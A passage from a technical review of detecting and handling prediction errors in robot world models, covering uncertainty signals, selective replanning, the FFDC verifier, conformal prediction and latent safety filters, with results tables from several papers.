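- **Instability:** the model refines each prediction from noise in several steps. Measure how much its answer is still changing in the later steps.
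- **Spread between samples:** repeat the prediction from different random noise and compare the results.

All three signals also rise when a lot is moving in the scene, so Hansen and Wang divide each by the amount of motion. On 9,000 held-out sequences of 24 frames, each then had a rank correlation of about 0.8 in size with the quality of the rollout. They also tested how well the signals identified tasks where the model ignored actions, and tasks where its rollout was no better than repeating the last frame. The AUROC scores were:

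| Signal | Actions ignored | Rollout no better than a still frame |
|---|---|---|
| Round-trip error | 0.887 | 0.919 |
| Instability | 0.868 | 0.939 |
| Spread between samples | 0.873 | 0.934 |
| Amount of motion alone | 0.803 | 0.927 |
| Distance from the training data | 0.814 | 0.731 |

The amount of motion did almost as well as the three signals in the last column, probably because of how the test defines failure. When little moves, a still frame is almost a perfect prediction, so the model can hardly beat it. The three signals are divided by motion, so they also rise in those scenes, and they may succeed partly by identifying scenes where little happens. The signals had a clearer advantage over motion in detecting ignored actions. The scores also compare whole tasks, so they don't show whether the signals could pick the step at which to end a rollout.

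The warning signs can also guide data collection. For each of ten new tasks, Hansen and Wang used the model to find trajectories with a high round-trip error and ran them in the simulator. After the model was trained on 50 of these per task, together with data from ten familiar tasks, planning with it scored an average of 0.325 on a scale from 0 to 1, up from 0.276. Training on random behaviour lowered the score to 0.228, while data from experts or human players raised it to 0.362. With only three test episodes per task, the smaller differences are uncertain.

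Hansen and Wang conclude that hallucination is mainly a problem of data coverage. The slippery floor is a coverage problem in one sense, since varied friction in the training data might have prevented the error. But these signals can't detect every coverage problem. A rollout in which the block stops as usual contains only familiar images, so it would probably pass the round-trip test. Hansen and Wang tested held-out data and new tasks, but not familiar tasks with altered physics.

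### Newer detectors

Other methods look for errors in smaller pieces of a prediction. *HaWMPO* (2026) trains a network to score each eight-frame section of a robot video. The training targets come from comparing generated sections with real recordings of the same actions, including failed attempts, on measures such as depth and object movement. *MEND* (2026) works on latent models that divide the scene into patches. It finds that as errors grow, they become concentrated in fewer patches, and it corrects only the suspicious ones.

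*Lucid Dreaming for World Models* (2026) addresses changed rules more directly. It also argues that existing uncertainty estimates stay low for things the model has never experienced, and it adds a measure of doubt to the latent state. This measure accumulates along a rollout and reduces the weight of later steps in both learning and planning. In tests on four kinds of world model, the measure rose when a rollout drifted, before the agent had acted on that rollout, but when the world itself had changed, it rose only after the agent had observed the result.

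## Can the agent test its predictions against what it observes?

Once a robot has taken a step, it can compare where its foot landed with where the model predicted it would land. The difference between the two, called the observed residual, can reveal errors that the model's uncertainty estimates miss. When *Nothing to Disagree About* made the floor slippery partway through an episode, the residual doubled while ensemble disagreement fell. An agent can therefore execute part of a plan, compare the results with its predictions, and continue only while they agree.

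### Replanning only when necessary

In MPC, a planner often executes one action and discards the rest of the plan, even if the plan's predictions were accurate. Remonda, Veas and Luzhnica studied how much of the plan an agent could keep, mainly to save computation, in *Acting upon Imagination* (2021). They used an ensemble and CEM, as Chua and colleagues had, and planned 25 or 30 steps ahead. When the agent balanced a pole on a cart, the average prediction error grew with the number of steps since the last plan. Yet some plans were more accurate after 19 steps than the average plan was after one.

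They tested four rules for continuing with a plan:

- **Recent error:** the latest error is no larger than is normal for the first step of a new plan.
- **Confidence bounds:** the observed state lies within the range that the ensemble predicted.
- **Future states:** the model simulates the remaining actions again from the observed state, and the predicted states have hardly changed.
- **Future rewards:** the model does the same, and the predicted rewards have hardly changed.

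Suppose the robot's stride covers 45 cm instead of the predicted 50, and first-step errors rarely exceed 3 cm. Under the first rule, the robot replans. Under the last rule, it replans only if being 5 cm further back changes the rewards predicted for its remaining strides, which is unlikely on an open floor but likely just before a stair.

The two rules that look ahead saved the most computation. With a model trained in advance, the reward rule kept the pole balanced without a drastic loss in performance while replanning on only 9% of steps. On a simulated running cheetah, performance fell sharply once the agent replanned on fewer than 60% of steps. Remonda and colleagues reported the highest reward from ten runs, so a typical run would score lower. Both rules also judge the remaining actions with the same model, so they can repeat its mistakes.

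### FFDC-WAM

World action models (WAMs) predict what a robot's camera will see together with the actions that should make it happen. Each prediction can take about two seconds, so the robot normally executes a fixed number of actions before requesting another. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust Imagination*, added a small network called FFDC that checks whether the remaining actions still make sense. This verifier receives:

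- the latest camera image,
- the world model's predicted frames for the moments just before and after the present,
- the next planned actions,
- the world model's internal representation of the written instruction.

The world model computes everything except the camera image once per plan, so each check takes only 0.015 seconds. The verifier outputs a number between 0 and 1, and the robot continues if that number is at least 0.5 and replans otherwise.

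Wang and colleagues trained the verifier on short action sequences labelled as executable or not. The executable ones came from demonstrations and a few successful runs. The others came from a few failed runs and from demonstrations the researchers altered by swapping actions, reversing gripper commands, adding noise to the second half of a sequence, or shrinking its final movements. They acknowledge that these examples may not cover all the ways a real plan can go wrong.

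They tested the system on 50 simulated tasks with randomised conditions, running each task 100 times:

| Method | Success | Planning calls | Time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, 16 actions per plan | 85.66% | 5.47 | 24.5 s |
| Retrained model, 16 actions per plan | 83.76% | 4.76 | 22.0 s |
| Retrained model, 64 actions per plan | 87.40% | 1.68 | 13.7 s |
| Retrained model, replanning on pixel mismatch | 85.10% | 2.03 | 31.0 s |
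| Retrained model, replanning on feature mismatch | 85.44% | 1.77 | 16.6 s |
| Retrained model with FFDC | 88.20% | 1.69 | 16.2 s |

The full system, which combines a verifier with a model retrained to plan 64 actions ahead, succeeded 2.54 percentage points more often than the original model and made 69% fewer planning calls. Executing all 64 actions without a check accounts for 1.74 points of the gain and all of the reduction in calls. The verifier added the other 0.80 points and made each task 2.5 seconds slower. If the runs were independent, the standard error of that 0.80-point gain would be about 0.65 points, so the verifier's benefit here is uncertain. Its benefit was larger, at 1.44 points, when conditions were not randomised.

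The verifier helped more on a physical robot than in simulation. On six tasks with a two-armed Unitree G1D, success rose from 61.67% when the robot always executed 64 actions to 75.00% with the verifier, which needed only 3% more planning calls. Real motors vary, so plans may go wrong more often on a physical robot. The scores for individual tasks are all multiples of 5%, which suggests only about 20 attempts at each.

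The verifier's warnings were informative but not reliable. Wang and colleagues compared about 2,000 simulated episodes with matching runs that always executed 64 actions. Those runs failed 77.8% of the time when the verifier had called for a new plan, and 31.6% of the time when it had not. On the five hardest tasks, success was 76.4% with the full verifier and 74.0% with no verifier. Removing the current camera image from the verifier's input lowered success to 72.4%, which was no better than using no verifier.

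### Why image mismatch is a weak trigger

Replanning whenever the predicted and observed images differed too much gave a lower success rate than executing all 64 actions unchecked. A shadow can change thousands of pixels without affecting the plan, while a cup slipping slightly in the gripper changes only a few. Comparing pixels was also slow, at 1.16 seconds per check, because the world model had to turn its predicted features into images first.

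Qin, Tan and Wang (2026), in *Future Anchored Verification and Online Recovery for World Action Models*, compared several detectors on the same recorded episodes. They set each detector's threshold to raise an alarm on 5% of successful episodes. In their results below, AUPRC summarises the share of alarms that are correct as the threshold varies:

| Detector | AUROC | AUPRC | Failures detected |
|---|---|---|---|
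| Pixel difference | 0.956 | 0.472 | 67.6% |
| Distance between image features | 0.944 | 0.401 | 73.5% |
| Trained verifier | 0.992 | 0.781 | 97.1% |

The simple distances have a high AUROC but a low AUPRC because failures are rare. The robot failed in about 2% of episodes, so 1,000 episodes would contain about 21 failures, while a 5% false-alarm rate would produce about 49 false alarms. The detection rates are also imprecise, since they are consistent with a test set containing only 34 failures.

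A robot that detects a failure may still be unable to recover from it. Replanning at each alarm removed only 3.3% of the failures. WAMs learn mostly from successful demonstrations, which contain few examples of states such as having just dropped a bottle. Qin and colleagues therefore gave a vision-language model both the current image and the predicted frame that the robot had failed to reach, and it wrote a short correction, such as an instruction to pick up the bottle. These corrections removed 11.6% of failures, or about 10 in 4,000 episodes.

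### Conformal prediction

The verifier's threshold of 0.5 doesn't correspond to any stated risk of failure. Conformal prediction sets a limit on the error that should hold with a chosen probability. For the position of the robot's foot, it works as follows:

1. Hold back some steps from training, say 19, and measure the model's error on each.
2. Choose how often the limit may fail, α, say 10%.
3. Sort the errors from smallest to largest and take the one in position (1 − α)(19 + 1) = 18. Suppose it is 3.1 cm.
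4. Draw a circle with a radius of 3.1 cm around the next predicted position.

The foot has at least a 90% chance of landing inside the circle. If the new error comes from the same conditions as the other 19, it is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the ranking, so it has an 18 in 20 chance of being among the smallest 18. This holds for any model and any shape of error distribution, although a worse model produces a larger circle.

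The argument assumes that the 20 errors are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. Consecutive steps of one walk usually violate this assumption because each step depends on the one before. It also fails if the floor was dry in the held-back data and is now wet. Even when the assumption holds, the 90% is only an average over all steps.

Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, use a version that doesn't need exchangeability. It updates the allowed failure rate after each observation:

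αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + λ(α − errₜ)

Here errₜ is 1 if the last error exceeded the limit (a miss) and 0 if it didn't, and λ sets the speed of adjustment. A lower αₜ gives a wider limit. With α = 0.2 and λ = 0.05, each miss lowers αₜ by 0.04 and each success raises it by 0.01, so the changes cancel out when one step in five is a miss.

After T steps, the share of misses differs from α by at most (max(α, 1 − α) + λ)/(Tλ), whatever causes the errors. With these settings, the maximum difference is 17 percentage points after 100 steps and 1.7 after 1,000. The guarantee covers only the average over time, so the limit could still fail several times in a row as the robot starts up the stairs.

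### Latent safety filters

Like UPSi and Dyna-SAuR, a latent safety filter overrides unsafe actions, but it works with learned features instead of physical state. It uses a safety value, V(z), which measures how close the robot will come to failure from latent state z even if it acts as safely as possible:

V(z) = min{l(z), maxₐ V(z′)}

A classifier supplies l(z), which is negative in failure states. The predicted state after action a is z′. A negative V means failure is unavoidable. If V at the predicted next state is above a small margin, the robot executes its policy's action. Otherwise, a fallback policy trained for safety takes over.

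A latent safety filter learns its value function V from imagined rollouts, so errors in the model cause errors in V. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives an example in which a simulated car drives into a hazard that its training data didn't cover, and the imagined rollout shows the car jumping out of the hazard to a safe place. The paper's filter, UNISafe, therefore treats a transition as a failure when an ensemble's predictions disagree by more than a set limit.

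UNISafe uses conformal prediction to set this limit. Steps within a trajectory aren't exchangeable, so it calculates one score for each held-out trajectory and assumes that whole trajectories are exchangeable. This bounds how often the filter mistakes familiar behaviour for unfamiliar, but doesn't guarantee that the filter will recognise unfamiliar behaviour.

In one test, a simulated arm had to pull the middle block from a stack of three without toppling the top one. The results from 1,000 starting positions were:

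| Filter | Success | Failure | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| Safety value without uncertainty | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% |
| UNISafe with a simpler uncertainty measure | 54% | 18% | 28% |

UNISafe normally compares the ensemble members' full predicted distributions. The version in the last row used only the variance of their mean predictions. It failed slightly less often but was so cautious that the arm completed fewer tasks than it did without a filter.

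### A safety value that responds to the residual

*When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) tested these filters on a simulated car that entered a slippery area, where it moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. UNISafe's disagreement score was no higher inside the area than outside it, and the car crashed. Huriot and colleagues' filter, ACoFi, also failed. It becomes more cautious when a new observation lowers its safety estimate, but the same value function produces both the old and new estimates. ACoFi's error score stayed at zero for several steps after the car entered the area.

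Cao and Bansal instead measure the distance between the predicted latent state and the one the encoder infers from the new observation. Adaptive conformal inference converts the history of these residuals into a radius, q, with an upper limit set from held-back trajectories. The filter then replaces the safety value of the next predicted state, ẑ, with the lowest value within that radius:

V̄(ẑ) = min V(z) over all z with ‖z − ẑ‖ ≤ q

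For example, let V be the distance from the robot's foot to the edge of a stair, and let the fallback policy take over at 2 cm or less. The model predicts that the next step will leave the foot 6 cm from the edge. If recent residuals give a radius of 1 cm, the worst case is 5 cm and the robot continues. If its foot has been sliding and the radius has grown to 5 cm, the worst case is 1 cm and the fallback takes over. Unlike a single threshold on the residual, this rule would let the robot continue with the same 5 cm radius in the middle of the floor.

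In the slippery area, the residual rose at once and the filter steered the car away from the obstacle. In a second simulation, an arm had to move a globe past a vase. With delayed camera images or a changed model time step, UNISafe had the fewest failures but often stalled, while the new filter completed the task most often.

They also tested the filters on a physical arm that used a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin. They replayed recorded actions on the arm to see whether the filters would prevent the failures in those recordings. With camera images delayed by ten steps, the new filter prevented twice as many failures as the best alternative.

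The formal guarantee is much weaker than these results. It limits how often the residual exceeds the radius, not how often accidents happen. With the settings for the physical arm, the theorem allows the residual to exceed the radius on up to 62% of the steps in a 100-step run, and that limit holds with only 75% probability. The theorem also assumes that new trajectories are exchangeable with the held-out ones, but a changed environment or the fallback policy's actions can violate this assumption. The upper limit on the radius is also based on ordinary trajectories, so the filter may not become conservative enough when errors are unusually large.

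### How many safe actions does a filter refuse?

A filter can prevent accidents by rejecting almost everything. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, measure how much of this caution results from the features the filter uses. They group similar latent states and actions into cells and consider a filter that makes one decision per cell. If a cell contains 90 safe transitions and 10 unsafe ones, the filter must reject all 100 to reject the unsafe ones. The overlap is the share of all safe transitions that fall in such mixed cells. They prove that the filter must reject at least that share of safe transitions to reject every unsafe transition in the data.

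They tested three sets of features in a simulated maze, where a ball had to avoid the walls and a block that was visible only in the camera images. For the results on refused and accepted actions, they trained a classifier on each set and used conformal prediction to limit the share of unsafe actions it accepted to about 2%:

| Features | Overlap | Safe actions refused | Unsafe actions near the block accepted | Goals reached |
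|---|---|---|---|---|
| World model's own | 0.96–0.97 | 30.2% | 15.3% | 39% |
| World model trained with safety labels | 0.94–0.96 | 31.8% | 11.6% | 32% |
| Separate network trained only on safety | 0.44–0.46 | 16.1% | 2.9% | 72% |

The world model's features had lost almost all information about the block, so its filter couldn't distinguish an action that would hit the block from a safe one. The filter met the overall 2% limit but accepted 15.3% of the unsafe actions that involved the block. With the separate network, the planner reached as many goals as it did with no filter, and the share of episodes ending in a collision fell from 48% to 7%.

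These results come from one maze and one world model. The 2% limit applies to random actions like those in the log, and Mootz and colleagues leave extending it to a planner's actions for future work.

### What a match can't show

The residual reveals an error only after the robot has acted. If the robot walks across a dry floor for 11 steps and reaches a wet stair on the 12th, the residual can stay near zero until its foot slips. The earlier matches show that the model was accurate on the floor but provide little evidence about the stair. A fallback policy can help only if the robot still has time to recover after the first large residual.

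A plan can also fail even when its predictions are right. *GreenWAM* (2026), which presents a world action model, describes a robot that correctly predicted it would place blocks in the wrong order, then did so. In its tests without randomised scenes, success stayed between 86% and 96% for all but the 6% of episodes with the largest prediction errors. Moderate differences in image error were therefore a poor predictor of whether the robot would succeed.

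During wholly offline training, an agent can't compare its predictions with real outcomes for the new actions it tries in imagined rollouts. After deployment, it could check each of the world model's predictions against what it observes, but by then any errors in the rollouts have already affected the policy.
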